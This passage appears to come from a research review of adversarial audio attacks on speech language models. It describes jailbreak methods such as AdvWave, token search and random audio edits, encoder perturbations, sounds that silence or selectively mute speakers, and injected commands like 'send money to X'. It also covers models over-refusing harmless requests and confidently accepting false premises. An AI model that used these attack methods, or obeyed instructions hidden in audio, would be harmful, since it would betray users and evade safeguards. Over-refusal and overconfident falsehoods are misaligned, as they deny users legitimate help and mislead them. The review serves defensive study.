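| 0.12 | (0.52, 0.10) | 0.280 | 0.240 | b |

The change of 0.05 vanishes, because the vector stays in the same cell, the region in which every vector gets the same token. The change of 0.12 crosses the boundary, and the rounded vector jumps by 1, more than eight times as far as the original vector moved. With continuous input, 0.05 and 0.12 would both reach the next stage as they are. (The backbone looks up its own learned vector for each token, so the jump it sees can be larger or smaller than the distance between codebook entries.)

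The smallest change that switches the token from a to b is

d = ( ‖h − b‖² − ‖h − a‖² ) / ( 2 ‖a − b‖ )

which here is (0.37 − 0.17) / 2 = 0.10. Rounding protects a frame well if its vector lies deep inside a cell and hardly at all if it lies near a boundary. A larger codebook preserves more detail but tends to have smaller cells, so boundaries are closer.

A recording also has many frames, and some will probably lie near a boundary. At GLM-4-Voice's rate, the eight-second voice message becomes 100 tokens. If slight noise had a 5% chance of changing each token independently, the chance that all 100 stayed the same would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Later processing can magnify a change. Wang and colleagues merge each run of identical tokens into one, so a single changed frame in the middle of a run produces three tokens instead of one.

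### Getting past the missing gradient

Projected gradient descent gets no useful direction through the rounding step because the slope is zero within a cell. Kang and colleagues call this problem gradient shattering. Chen, Song and colleagues did not try to solve it and attacked the two token models in their tests, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO, only by transfer, even when they assumed full access to the target.

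But the encoder before the rounding step still has gradients. In the example, the attacker can use them to calculate how to alter the waveform so that h moves towards b, without needing the token's gradient. AdvWave first searches for a sequence of tokens that makes the backbone give the target answer. It then uses the encoder's gradients to adjust the waveform until each frame's vector lies near the entry for its target token and away from the others.

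This was how AdvWave reached the 60% success rate on SpeechGPT reported earlier. When Peng and colleagues ran the white-box version on 50 requests, without requiring the added sound to pass as everyday noise, compliance rose from 6% to 66% on SpeechGPT. It rose from 4% to 84% on Qwen2-Audio and from 66% to 88% on LLaMA-Omni, which are both continuous models. SpeechGPT had the lowest rate after the attack in both studies, as we would expect if rounding gave some protection. However, Kang and colleagues think the likely reason is SpeechGPT's extensive training on user conversations, and we can't separate the two explanations with only one token model.

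An attacker can also work without gradients. In *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) appended 200 random speech tokens to a harmful spoken request. At each position they tried several replacements and kept the one that made the target answer most likely. This requires the model's loss for each attempt, but not its weights. They then turned the sequence into sound with a speech synthesiser and adjusted the sound until SpeechGPT's tokenizer converted it back into the intended tokens.

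They tested 60 questions from six forbidden categories and judged the answers mainly by hand:

| Input to SpeechGPT | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful question in plain speech | 23% |
| Spoken fictional scenario | 75% |
| Optimised tokens alone, without the spoken question | 83% |
| Spoken question followed by optimised tokens | 89% |

The token search took about 363 rounds per question, and the result hardly depended on which of three voices read the question. Rounding clearly did not make SpeechGPT safe. But a fictional scenario, which requires no knowledge of the tokenizer, succeeded 75% of the time, which suggests that the model's refusals were already weak.

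The attack also changed the recording far more than the perturbations in *SpeechGuard* did. It added a long string of new sounds and resynthesised the rest, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it often needs noise across the whole recording, which lowers the quality. The study therefore does not show whether a change about 60 dB below the speech, which was enough to jailbreak the continuous models in *SpeechGuard*, could also jailbreak a token model.

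An attacker can also run the rounding step normally but ignore it when calculating gradients, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression. This is a case of backward pass differentiable approximation. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) uses the technique to check for defences that stop a naive attacker but not an adaptive one. The paper also describes earlier attacks on image tokenizers that shift the vectors before rounding. Some of those attacks steered a model's image caption towards text chosen by the attacker.

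Research on these weaknesses is very recent. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, published in February 2026, reports finding no earlier study of its subject. The small number of published attacks on tokenizers is therefore weak evidence that they are robust.

### Token models in JALMBench

GLM-4-Voice, which processes speech tokens together with text tokens, is the main example in favour of tokens. In *JALMBench*, it complied with five of 50 harmful requests when they were typed and six when they were spoken. Peng and colleagues attribute these similar rates to closely aligned representations of text and speech. When they plotted the model's final-layer vectors in two dimensions, the groups for text and speech overlapped. In LLaMA-Omni, all spoken requests, harmful or not, fell into one cluster.

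Peng and colleagues conclude that tokens, combined with training on mixed sequences of speech and text, are the most promising design for carrying refusals over to speech. Their results give reasons for caution. In a larger set of 246 requests, Qwen2-Audio complied with 6.9% of the typed requests and 7.3% of the spoken ones, even though its input is continuous. For GLM-4-Voice, the paper's text reports 18.7% for typed requests and 19.5% for spoken ones, but a table comparing voices lists 26.4% for the same spoken set. If the table is right, speech raised compliance by nearly eight points. The mixed training alone could also explain GLM-4-Voice's behaviour, without the rounding of speech features to tokens.

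Discrete tokens are also not always closer to text inside the backbone than continuous features are. Wang and colleagues fed the same words to Llama 3.1-8B as speech and as text and compared the vectors at each layer. With discrete tokens, the similarity between speech and text rose up to layer 22 and then fell. With continuous features, it kept rising until about layer 28.

*JALMBench* includes ten open models, three with discrete tokens and seven with continuous input. Peng and colleagues do not average their attack results by input type. Giving each model equal weight produces these averages for the 50 requests:

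| Test | Discrete tokens | Continuous input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 16% | 21% |
| Repeated random audio edits (BoN) | 89% | 92% |
| Fixed set of audio edits (AMSE) | 70% | 57% |
| AdvWave, by rewording the request | 92% | 99% |

BoN generates 600 versions of each recording with different speeds, pitches, volumes and background sounds. AMSE makes 18 versions with preset changes, such as a new accent or added noise. The AdvWave figures come from its black-box version, in which a language model rewords the request for up to 30 rounds and a synthetic voice reads out the result. None of the four tests uses a perturbation computed from gradients.

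The difference in plain speech comes entirely from one model. LLaMA-Omni complied with 66% of the requests, and without it the continuous average is

(7 × 21 − 66) / 6 ≈ 13.5%

which is below the 16% for token models. In the larger set of 246 requests, the two averages are almost the same even with LLaMA-Omni included, at 24.8% for tokens and 25.9% for continuous input. For the fixed audio edits, the token models did worse. That could be because the edits pushed many frames across cell boundaries, but with only three token models, the weaknesses of one could also produce the whole gap.

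The models differ in their backbones, training data, safety training and how well they understand speech. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, two of the three token models, complied much more often with typed requests than with spoken ones, which Peng and colleagues attribute to poor performance on audio. Chen, Song and colleagues found that plain harmful requests usually worked better in speech than in text, but SpeechGPT was a notable exception. If a model complies less because it misunderstands the question, its tokens don't make it safer in any useful sense.

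### Ordinary noise

*StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that noise that left speech perfectly intelligible could drastically change the token sequences of common speech tokenizers. Small disturbances therefore often fail to stay within a cell, which weakens the advantage tokens would otherwise have. The paper attributes this instability to a single rounding path, in which nothing corrects a wrong choice, and to training that rewards the final output but not stable tokens. Its own tokenizer, also called StableToken, processes the sound in several parallel branches, which vote on each bit of the token.

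Instability may help to explain why random noise jailbroke SpeechGPT far more often than the continuous models in *SpeechGuard*. SpeechGPT's safety training also differed from theirs, so this is only a possible explanation.

Wang and colleagues provide a much better controlled comparison, though they tested no attacks. They used the same speech encoders, backbones and training settings for both kinds of input. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. The table shows results for clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech and noisy recordings from CHiME-4.

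| Encoder and backbone | Clean, tokens | Clean, continuous | Noisy, tokens | Noisy, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, Qwen1.5-0.5B | 4.56% | 4.91% | 13.35% | 8.62% |
| WavLM, Qwen1.5-0.5B | 4.72% | 2.92% | 12.94% | 8.68% |
| HuBERT, Llama 3.1-8B | 2.56% | 1.76% | 10.56% | 5.72% |
| WavLM, Llama 3.1-8B | 2.96% | 1.65% | 9.13% | 5.43% |

With HuBERT and the small backbone, tokens were slightly more accurate than continuous features on clean speech but made about 55% more errors in noise. Another table in the same paper gives 16.76% instead of 13.35% for what seems to be the same token model, which would make the gap larger. The larger backbone reduced errors for both types of input, but tokens still did worse in noise.

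The disadvantage depends partly on training. An extra 960 hours of clean speech reduced the token model's error rate from 16.76% to 11.37% and the continuous model's from 8.62% to 6.59%. Tokens were better for identifying individual speech sounds, and training with them took only 21% to 27% as long. They were much worse for emotion recognition. With HuBERT and the small backbone, their accuracy was 39%, against 57% for continuous features, so rounding had evidently removed information that a helpful assistant might need.

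Wang and colleagues also found that the rarest 20% of tokens made up only about 5% of all occurrences, so the backbone had little training on them. A fixed vocabulary therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to handle every token equally well. An attacker might be able to steer speech onto the rare tokens, where the model's behaviour may be less predictable, but this is speculative because the study didn't test it.

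### A perturbation aimed at the encoder

Noise pushes vectors in random directions, whereas an attacker can choose the direction that crosses the most boundaries. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack, T-SemAttack, which alters a recording so that the encoder's vectors point in directions as different as possible from the original ones. Because it works on the vectors before rounding, it applies to both discrete and continuous systems.

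The attack computes each perturbation using the encoders of S3Tokenizer, HuBERT and Whisper at once, along with a traditional set of frequency measurements. Targeting features that they share should help the perturbation transfer to systems whose gradients the attacker can't access. The loss also penalises changes that are too loud for the speech to mask.

At full strength, the perturbation changed 99.88% of S3Tokenizer's tokens, while random noise of the same energy changed 56.12%. This is direct evidence that rounding didn't absorb the change. But the test favoured the attacker, because S3Tokenizer's encoder was one of the networks used to compute the perturbation. In the main tests, the perturbation was also only about 16 to 18 dB quieter than the speech, which made it more than 40 dB louder than SpeechGuard's perturbations.

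The attack also worked against Qwen2-Audio, which takes continuous input, raising its word error rate from 3% to 97% on one collection of recordings. Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder, so the attacker again had access to a closely related network.

T-SemAttack makes speech systems misinterpret speech. It doesn't target a particular answer, so these results do not show that it can make a model comply with a harmful request. To jailbreak a model, an attacker must choose useful tokens as well as disrupt the original ones, as AdvWave and the token search of Ma and colleagues do.

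### A tokenizer trained to resist the attack

Zhang and colleagues also built a more robust tokenizer, ROSETok. They trained the base version on about 96,700 hours of Chinese and English speech. The input contained random noise, but the tokenizer had to reconstruct the clean recording and produce vectors similar to those Whisper's encoder produces for clean speech. They made a second version, ROSETok-AAF, by training the base version further on 2,000 recordings altered by T-SemAttack.

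The team compared tokenizers by feeding each one's vectors to a small language model with 135 million parameters, which had to recognise the intent of spoken commands. They trained this model on clean speech only. The table gives its scores out of 100.

| Tokenizer | Clean speech | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer | 54.1 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
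| StableToken, before rounding | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| StableToken, after rounding | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |
| ROSETok-Base | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok-AAF | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken did very well in random noise but lost most of its score under the attack, so resistance to random noise does not reliably predict resistance to adversarial changes. ROSETok-Base kept much more of its score, even though it was trained only with random noise. Training on attacked recordings raised the score under attack by another 15.5 points but lowered the score in random noise by 3.6 points.

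In a smaller experiment, the team tested which parts of the training mattered. With both noisy training and Whisper as a teacher, a simple classifier scored 61.1 on clean commands and 60.0 on noisy ones. Without noisy training, the clean score rose to 69.3 but the noisy score fell to 11.4. Without Whisper as a teacher, both scores fell below 8.

These results support training the encoder for robustness, but they don't show that ROSETok's tokens are safe. Except for the second StableToken row, all the scores were computed from the vectors before rounding, so they measure ROSETok's encoder, not its codebook. The team also tested ROSETok-AAF against the same attack used to train it. A harder test would compute new perturbations on ROSETok itself, because an attacker who knows a product uses ROSETok would attack its encoder directly. The task was to recognise commands, so it didn't test refusals.

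### A test that would separate the two

A decisive experiment would start with two models like those of Wang and colleagues, with the same encoder, backbone and speech data. One would receive the continuous vectors and the other their rounded versions. Both would get the same safety training in text and speech. Before any attack, the researchers would check that the two models understood spoken questions equally well and refused the same number of harmful ones.

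They would then attack each model with methods designed for it. Projected gradient descent would be enough for the continuous model. On the token model, they would try a two-stage attack, a gradient attack that ignores the rounding, and a direct token search, and count only the most successful. Both attackers would have the same limits on loudness and computation. The main result would be the attack success rate at each loudness level, with random noise as a control. They would also test several codebook sizes to see whether larger cells help protect the model.

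If attacks on the token model needed a clearly louder perturbation to reach the same success rate, rounding would provide some protection. If the success rates for the two models matched at each loudness once the attacker had adapted, rounding would only increase the computation needed for the attack. No published study appears to have run this test for jailbreaks on speech language models.

The two StableToken rows are the closest to a direct comparison for speech, because they test the same encoder before and after rounding. The attack lowered the score by 61.7 points before rounding and 63.1 points after, so rounding gave no visible protection on this task. But the attack did not target StableToken in particular, and the task was recognising commands, which is much simpler than deciding whether to refuse a request.

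The closest evidence on refusals comes from images. In the Chameleon tests described earlier, the attack by Rando and colleagues succeeded much less often with the rounding step in place than with it bypassed. However, the attacker computed gradients through an imperfect substitute for the tokenizer, so an attack that controls the final tokens more precisely may overcome some of this protection.

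## Do attacks through sound make models less helpful?

In tests on public models, an added sound has made a model mishear the user, return nothing, or do a task the user did not ask for. Models are also less helpful when they refuse harmless requests, which is common even without an attack.

### Speech and text without an attack

Peri and colleagues scored helpfulness on 100 harmless questions about subjects such as coding, logic and mathematics, which a synthetic voice read aloud. SpeechGPT gave useful answers to 92% of the questions when they were written and 63% when they were spoken. The best of the team's own SpeechVerse models reached 81% on spoken questions, while Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on written training data, reached 88% on written ones. With only 100 questions, the 7-point gap between SpeechVerse and Mistral-7B could be due to chance, but SpeechGPT's 29-point drop almost certainly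 isn't.

SpeechGPT takes discrete tokens, so its drop in helpfulness is not evidence about continuous input. The problem is partly that models mishear questions. One model, asked how urbanization affects local water systems, explained organization instead. First training the speech model to transcribe raised helpfulness from 55% to 79% with Mistral-7B as the backbone, and from 26% to 42% with Flan-T5-XL.

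Later work also finds that models do worse on speech than on text. In *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025), speech models did about 25% worse on spoken input than their backbones did on text. The paper attributes about a third of the drop to abilities that the backbone lost during speech training, and the rest to a poor match between speech and text inside the model. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested four models on two benchmarks, and all four were less accurate on speech than on matched text. One explanation, which *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) takes from earlier research, is that speech sequences are longer than text sequences and each part carries less meaning.

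Better training can close much of the gap. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) raised one model's accuracy on spoken questions to 79.8%, slightly above its original 78.4% on written ones. The training also raised its accuracy on written questions to 83.8%, so a gap of four points remained.

Random noise lowers helpfulness too. When Peri and colleagues added noise 60 dB below the speech, the helpfulness scores of three of their models fell from 81% to 73%, from 79% to 70% and from 42% to 35%. With a thousand times as much noise energy, the scores were 69%, 71% and 30%. Any one of these drops might be due to chance, but scores were lower than with clean speech in all six comparisons. A fair test of an attack on helpfulness therefore needs a random-noise control as well as clean speech.

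### Making the model mishear

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, included such a control. They considered an attacker who plays background noise while somebody else talks to an assistant. The attacker wants to move the speech encoder's output as far as possible from what the clean speech would produce:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖², with every sample of δ between −ε and ε

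Here E is the encoder, x is the speech and δ is the noise. Like the encoder attack by Ziv and colleagues, this attack needs no gradients from the backbone. Each update leaves out a random half of the encoder's output values, so that the attack doesn't concentrate on a few of them.

The team computed the noise on 100 four-second clips of people reading audiobooks and tested it on 2,000 clips with Qwen2-Audio. They compared the model's transcript of each noisy clip with its transcript of the clean version. They also measured perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to its own words, and counted the attack as successful on a clip if the perplexity exceeded that of 99% of the clean clips.

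| Added noise | Limit ε (full scale = 1) | Word error rate | Clips with unusually high perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 21% | 5.7% |
| Computed | 0.01 | 28% | 15.5% |
| Random | 0.1 | 21% | 17.2% |
| Computed | 0.1 | 55% | 62.8% |

The computed noise caused far more errors than random noise at the higher limit, but the difference was only 7 percentage points at the lower limit. Louder random noise tripled the share of high-perplexity clips without changing the word error rate, so the two measures don't always agree. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about its answer rather than the answer's accuracy.

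The strong result also needed a loud sound. If the speech has a typical amplitude of a tenth of full scale, a limit of 0.1 allows noise as loud as the speech. The control may have been somewhat quieter than the attack. Sadasivan and colleagues say only that the two were comparable in magnitude, and random noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 has a third of the energy of noise that is always at one of those limits.

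To test the attack over the air, the researchers played the computed noise and 25 speech clips through a laptop speaker and recorded them with a phone. The model's average perplexity was about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the computed noise. In one example, the model turned a sentence about a man saddened by the loss of two friends into one about dating older women. The paper gives no word error rate for this test, so it is unclear how often the model got words wrong.

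### Making the model fall silent

A language model stops writing when it produces a special end token. If an attacker can make that token the most likely first choice, the user gets an empty answer. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) computed one fixed sound meant to do this when added to the start of any recording. They optimised it on about five hours of read speech and tested it on 2,939 other recordings.

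A 3.2-second sound silenced Qwen2-Audio on 99.9% of the recordings. A 0.64-second sound never silenced it but raised its word error rate from 5.2% to 14.1%. The longer sound also succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on three other collections of English speech. It was less reliable when both the language and the task changed, succeeding 59% of the time when the model was asked to translate German speech into French.

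The paper's headline figure of over 95% fits Qwen2-Audio much better than Granite-Speech, the other model in the study. The same length of sound silenced Granite-Speech on 98.5% of recordings when the model always chose the most likely next token. With beam search, which compares several possible continuations before choosing one, the success rate fell to 46%. Ma, Qian and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a setting that favours longer answers. When the attack failed to silence the model, it sometimes caused repeated phrases, so the user was not necessarily better off.

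Quieter sounds worked nearly as well on Qwen2-Audio. When their amplitude was limited to 0.005 of full scale, 97.2% of answers were still empty. The team calls such sounds imperceptible but reports no listening test. The sound also plays before the speech, so the voice doesn't mask it.

Silencing a model can be harmful as well as unhelpful. If a platform uses a speech model to check recordings for abuse, someone could put the sound at the start of an abusive recording so that the check returns nothing. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) showed the opposite failure in *Never Stop Speaking*, where they altered speech so that models kept producing meaningless output, which wastes computing power.

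### Silencing only some speakers

Ma, Qian and colleagues also computed sounds that suppress transcription for one group of speakers but not another. They optimised the sounds to make the model output the end token for recordings from the target group and a normal transcript for everyone else. During the attack, the model receives no label for the speaker's group, so the sound has to exploit whatever the model already detects in the voice.

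The table shows how often Qwen2-Audio returned nothing for the target group, with the added sound limited to 0.02 of full scale and with no limit.

| Group to silence | Group to spare | Silenced, no limit | Silenced, quieter sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Men | Women | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| English speakers | French speakers | 85.4% | 21.6% |
| French speakers | English speakers | 62.1% | 32.5% |
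| English speakers | Chinese speakers | 85.4% | 18.1% |
| Chinese speakers | English speakers | 92.6% | 63.7% |

The attack on women also silenced 14.7% of the men's recordings. Transcripts tended to be longer when the model was more confident that the speaker was male, so a man whose voice it mistakes for a woman's is more likely to be silenced. Attacks that selected speakers by language were more precise, silencing at most 2.6% of the group they were meant to spare, but the limit on loudness weakened them much more.

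This is a fairness problem because some users lose the service on account of who they are, while an average over all users may barely change. Suppose 2% of the recordings sent to a service are in Chinese and the rest are in English. A sound that silences 92.6% of the Chinese recordings and none of the English ones leaves

0.02 × 92.6% ≈ 1.9%

of all answers empty. The operator could easily take that for an ordinary fault, although Chinese speakers have lost nearly everything. In this experiment the operator would have had another clue, because the word error rate for English also rose, from 5.6% to 14.9%. With the quieter sound it rose only to 7.1%. Reporting results separately for each group would reveal the attack in either case.

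The experiments show that this kind of discrimination is technically possible, but they don't show how easily someone could carry it out against a product. The team needed the model's weights to compute the sound, and they added it directly to the audio files. They tested selective silencing only on Qwen2-Audio.

### Obeying someone other than the user

A model can understand speech correctly and still be unhelpful if an attacker changes the task it performs. In another experiment, Ma, Qian and colleagues computed a sound that made Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when the written instruction asked for a French translation. According to a language detector, the average probability that the answer was in French was 81% without the sound, while the probability that it was in English was 96% with it. The transcripts were nearly as accurate as those the model produced when the user asked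 for transcription, with a word error rate of 6.3% compared with 5.2%. The sound worked equally well when the instruction asked for a Chinese translation, although the team had not used such instructions to compute it.

The sound did not override every task. When asked to identify the speaker's gender and reply in French, the model still got the gender right 91.5% of the time, but it usually replied in English. The team had computed this sound using the model's own transcripts as targets. A version computed from human transcripts interfered more, and accuracy on the gender question fell to 56%.

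Sadasivan and colleagues computed noises two or four seconds long that made Qwen2-Audio write specific commands, namely "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X". Each of the twelve combinations of phrase, length and loudness succeeded in all ten attempts. The attempts differed only in the model's random choice of words, so they are much weaker evidence than ten different noises would be. The model also received only the noise, with no user speaking.

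Playing the noise through a laptop speaker and recording it with a phone initially reduced success to zero. The team then changed the noise at random during optimisation so that it would survive playback and recording. Shifting it in time and adding other noise did not help on their own. Success reached 70% when they combined time shifts with randomly removed frequency bands, and 100% when they used all three changes. "Hey Qwen" still succeeded every time when the team told the model to ignore background noise.

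Changing the recorded noise's sample rate by 20% in either direction also stopped the attack completely, as did compressing the noise with EnCodec, a neural network that shrinks audio files. A noise filter stopped it only at full strength. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects such processing could include it in the optimisation, as the researchers did with the time shifts.

These results fall well short of showing that an attacker could steal a payment. Writing "send money to X" doesn't send money, and the tests included neither a real wake-word detector nor a password check before a payment. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They also had full access to one open model, and they leave transfer to other models for future work.

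Third parties can also hide instructions in recordings that users give to an assistant. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to make commercial voice agents take unauthorised actions.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal needs no attacker. The average of 17.1% that Feng and colleagues found for undefended models conceals large differences. Voxtral-Small refused 1 of 100 harmless spoken requests and MOSS-Audio-4B refused 56. Without MOSS-Audio-4B, the average is

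(10 × 17.1 − 56) / 9 ≈ 12.8%

Models that refused more harmless requests did not reliably refuse more harmful ones. MOSS-Audio-4B complied with only 1% of plain harmful requests, and Voxtral-Small with 19%. Fun-Audio-Chat complied with none but refused only 14% of harmless requests, while Qwen3-Omni also complied with none and refused 25%. Caution therefore explains only part of the difference in how often models refused harmless requests.

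The choice of training data can make a model safer but less helpful. When Peri and colleagues trained their best model without general spoken instructions, safe answers to harmful questions rose from 84% to 92%, but useful answers to harmless questions fell from 81% to 54%.

Liao and colleagues used a harder set of harmless requests, a spoken version of XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution. (A typical trap for text models is a question about how to "kill" a computer process.) Refusal rates for their six models ranged from 3.2% to 36.8%, with an average of 16.9%. That average is almost the same as in Feng and colleagues' study, despite the harder requests, but the two studies tested mostly different models and counted refusals differently. Feng and colleagues used a language model as the judge and included evasive answers, whereas Liao and colleagues searched for typical refusal phrases.

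Both studies used harmless requests. In *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026), the words sound harmful by themselves, but background sounds, such as those of an emergency or a sports match, show that the request is harmless. Twelve models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused the most, and OpenAI's GPT-Audio refused 42.8%. Human annotators checked a tenth of the benchmark and considered 95.3% of those requests harmless in context.

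The results for models that appear in more than one study show how much the choice of test matters:

| Model | Feng and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Yang, Chun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | – | 36.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 25% | – | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 24% | 11.6% | – |
| Voxtral-Small | 1% | 3.2% | – |

Qwen2-Audio had the highest over-refusal rate in one study and the lowest in another. None of these figures shows that speech causes over-refusal, because that would require a comparison with the same requests in writing. They also count only refusals, so a model that misheard a question and answered a different one would not be penalised. Defences tend to raise these rates further.

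In *AOR-Bench*, a model that uses the background properly should refuse the harmful-sounding words when they come alone and answer when the background makes them harmless. Yang, Chun and colleagues combine the two in one score:

S = 2T(1 − O) / (T + 1 − O)

Here T is the share of requests refused without the background and O the share refused with it. For Qwen2-Audio, S is 0.828 and O is 0.178, so T is about 0.83, and the refusal rate fell from 83% to 18% with the background. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same calculation gives a fall from 83% to 66%. For GPT-Audio, it gives 42% without the background and 43% with it, so there is no sign that the background affected its refusals overall.

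Qwen2-Audio's large drop may reflect good understanding of context, or the background may have disturbed its refusals regardless of what the sounds meant. In earlier tests, adding silence or random noise to a typed request changed how often this model gave harmful answers. Playing the same words over an unrelated background would help to tell the two explanations apart.

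## Do attacks through sound make models less honest?

No published study appears to have used a model's gradients to alter a recording and then measured whether the model became less truthful, less well calibrated or less likely to admit ignorance. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with ordinary speech. When a voice in a recording mentions a sound that isn't there, or repeats a wrong answer, models often state the falsehood as fact.

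### What attack studies leave out

Peri and colleagues cite helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the criteria for an aligned system, but they score responses for safety, relevance and helpfulness. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field under six headings: hallucination, robustness, safety, privacy, fairness and authentication. Hallucination, which the survey defines as content that the audio doesn't support, covers part of what honesty requires, but the survey puts adversarial perturbations under other headings.

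*SoundBreak*, by Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), is the closest match to the missing study. They computed a perturbation shared across the soundtracks of many videos and tested it on models that answer questions about video. On VideoLLaMA2, the strongest version made 96% of previously correct answers wrong on one set of questions, but only 14% on another. The perturbation could also be far louder than those in SpeechGuard, because *SoundBreak* counts distortion as low whenever the original sound is stronger than the perturbation.

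Hussain and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever a correct answer becomes incorrect. Under that rule, an honest reply that the model could no longer make out the sound would count as a successful attack, just as a confident wrong answer would.

Telling the two apart requires a measure of confidence. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, compared five such measures on models that take in audio, without any attacker. For one of them, they drew ten answers to the same multiple-choice question and computed

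H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers that chose option k. If nine answers agree and one differs, H is 0.33. If they split evenly between two options, it is 0.69. A useful measure should be higher for questions that the model gets wrong. Measures based on the meaning of the answers did best on general listening tests, but on tests of hallucination and unanswerable questions, the best choice depended on the model and the test.

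An attacker could make such measures even less reliable. If a perturbation made a model give the same wrong answer ten times, H would be zero, the value for complete confidence. That would be a serious failure of calibration, and an accuracy score alone would not show it.

### Which errors are dishonest?

Askell and colleagues define honesty to include accuracy, calibration and candour about oneself. A model can be dishonest by this standard without intending to deceive anyone, but some false statements are better evidence of dishonesty than others.

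A model that describes a recording of ocean waves as traffic has misheard, which is an ordinary mistake unless it claims more certainty than its hearing justifies. The attack by Ziv and colleagues also caused a mishearing, by making a model transcribe words that nobody had said. Speech recognisers make such mistakes even without an attacker. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest version of Whisper tested invented coherent transcripts for 87% of recordings that contained no speech.

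If the model instead adds seagulls to its description of the waves because seagulls are common at the seaside, it presents a guess as something it heard. This is poor calibration, even if the model easily recognises seagulls.

Accepting a false premise can be a clearer case. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) played Gemini 3 Pro a recording of waves without seagulls. The model correctly answered no when asked whether seagulls were audible, but described them when asked how far away they seemed to be. Poor hearing can't easily explain the second answer, since the model had just answered the first question correctly. Arora and colleagues describe a similar inconsistency, in which a model can caption a clip accurately but still confirms a dog bark that isn't in it.

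In the last kind of failure, the model misreports how it reached its answer. For example, it might write that it recognised the seagulls by their cries when it had relied on the wording of the question. This could happen even when the answer is correct.

If a statement is dishonest only when it contradicts what the speaker knows, the mishearing is not dishonest, and the guess probably isn't either. Under the broader definition by Askell and colleagues, the guess is dishonest, and so is a mishearing reported with too much confidence.

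### A voice that mentions an absent sound

Seth and colleagues tested false premises with about 6,500 question-answer pairs. They started with recordings of everyday sounds and music whose human-written captions agreed with one another. For each recording, a language model proposed two absent sounds that would fit the scene and two that would not. They then asked about each sound directly ("Is a dog barking present in the audio?") or in a way that assumed it was there.

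The audio version of the attack placed a synthetic voice before the recording, with a remark such as "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance." The model was then asked either to describe everything it heard or to answer a question that assumed the sound was there. An attack succeeded if the response accepted that the sound was present. GPT-5.2 judged the responses and agreed with human judgements on 92.4% of 200 examples.

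The table gives the success rates for absent sounds that fit the scene.

| Model | Direct question | Question that assumes the sound | Spoken remark, request to describe | Spoken remark, question that assumes the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 15.6% | 89.0% | 58.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 71.1% | 38.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 64.3% | 90.7% | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28.3% | 79.2% | 94.6% | 96.7% |
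| Qwen3-Omni | 21.4% | 86.0% | 47.9% | 95.7% |
| R1-AQA | 80.1% | 77.6% | 10.5% | 93.2% |

Seth and colleagues conclude that false premises are substantially more effective in the audio than in the text. They point to Qwen2.5-Omni, whose rate rose from 28.3% to 94.6%, and to Audio Flamingo 3, whose rate for sounds that did not fit the scene rose from 1.9% to 53.4%. (Their table of results gives 58.5% for the second figure.)

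In these comparisons, the audio version does more than move the direct question from text into speech. It also adds a false premise and replaces a yes-or-no question with an open request. The form of the question can matter a lot. R1-AQA's rate fell from 80.1% to 10.5%, which may be because the model tends to answer yes.

A fairer comparison uses the assuming question with and without the spoken remark. For sounds that fit the scene, adding the remark raised the success rate in all six models, by 11 percentage points on average. For sounds that didn't fit, the average rise was about 4 points, and the rate fell for Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-4 Audio. The assuming question already succeeded often, which left limited room for an increase. But rewording the typed question without changing the audio raised the rate for fitting sounds by 44 points on average, so most of the problem is present without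 the spoken remark.

The team also looked at how confident Qwen2.5-Omni was when it wrongly answered yes. They report high confidence for 76.3% of sounds that fit the scene and 23.7% of those that did not. The two figures add up to 100%, so they probably show how the confident errors divide between the two groups. Fitting sounds produced more wrong answers to begin with, but at the rates for direct questions they would account for only

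28.3 / (28.3 + 23.6) ≈ 55%

of the errors if confidence played no part. The model does seem to be more confident about plausible falsehoods, which is the opposite of what a user would need in order to spot them.

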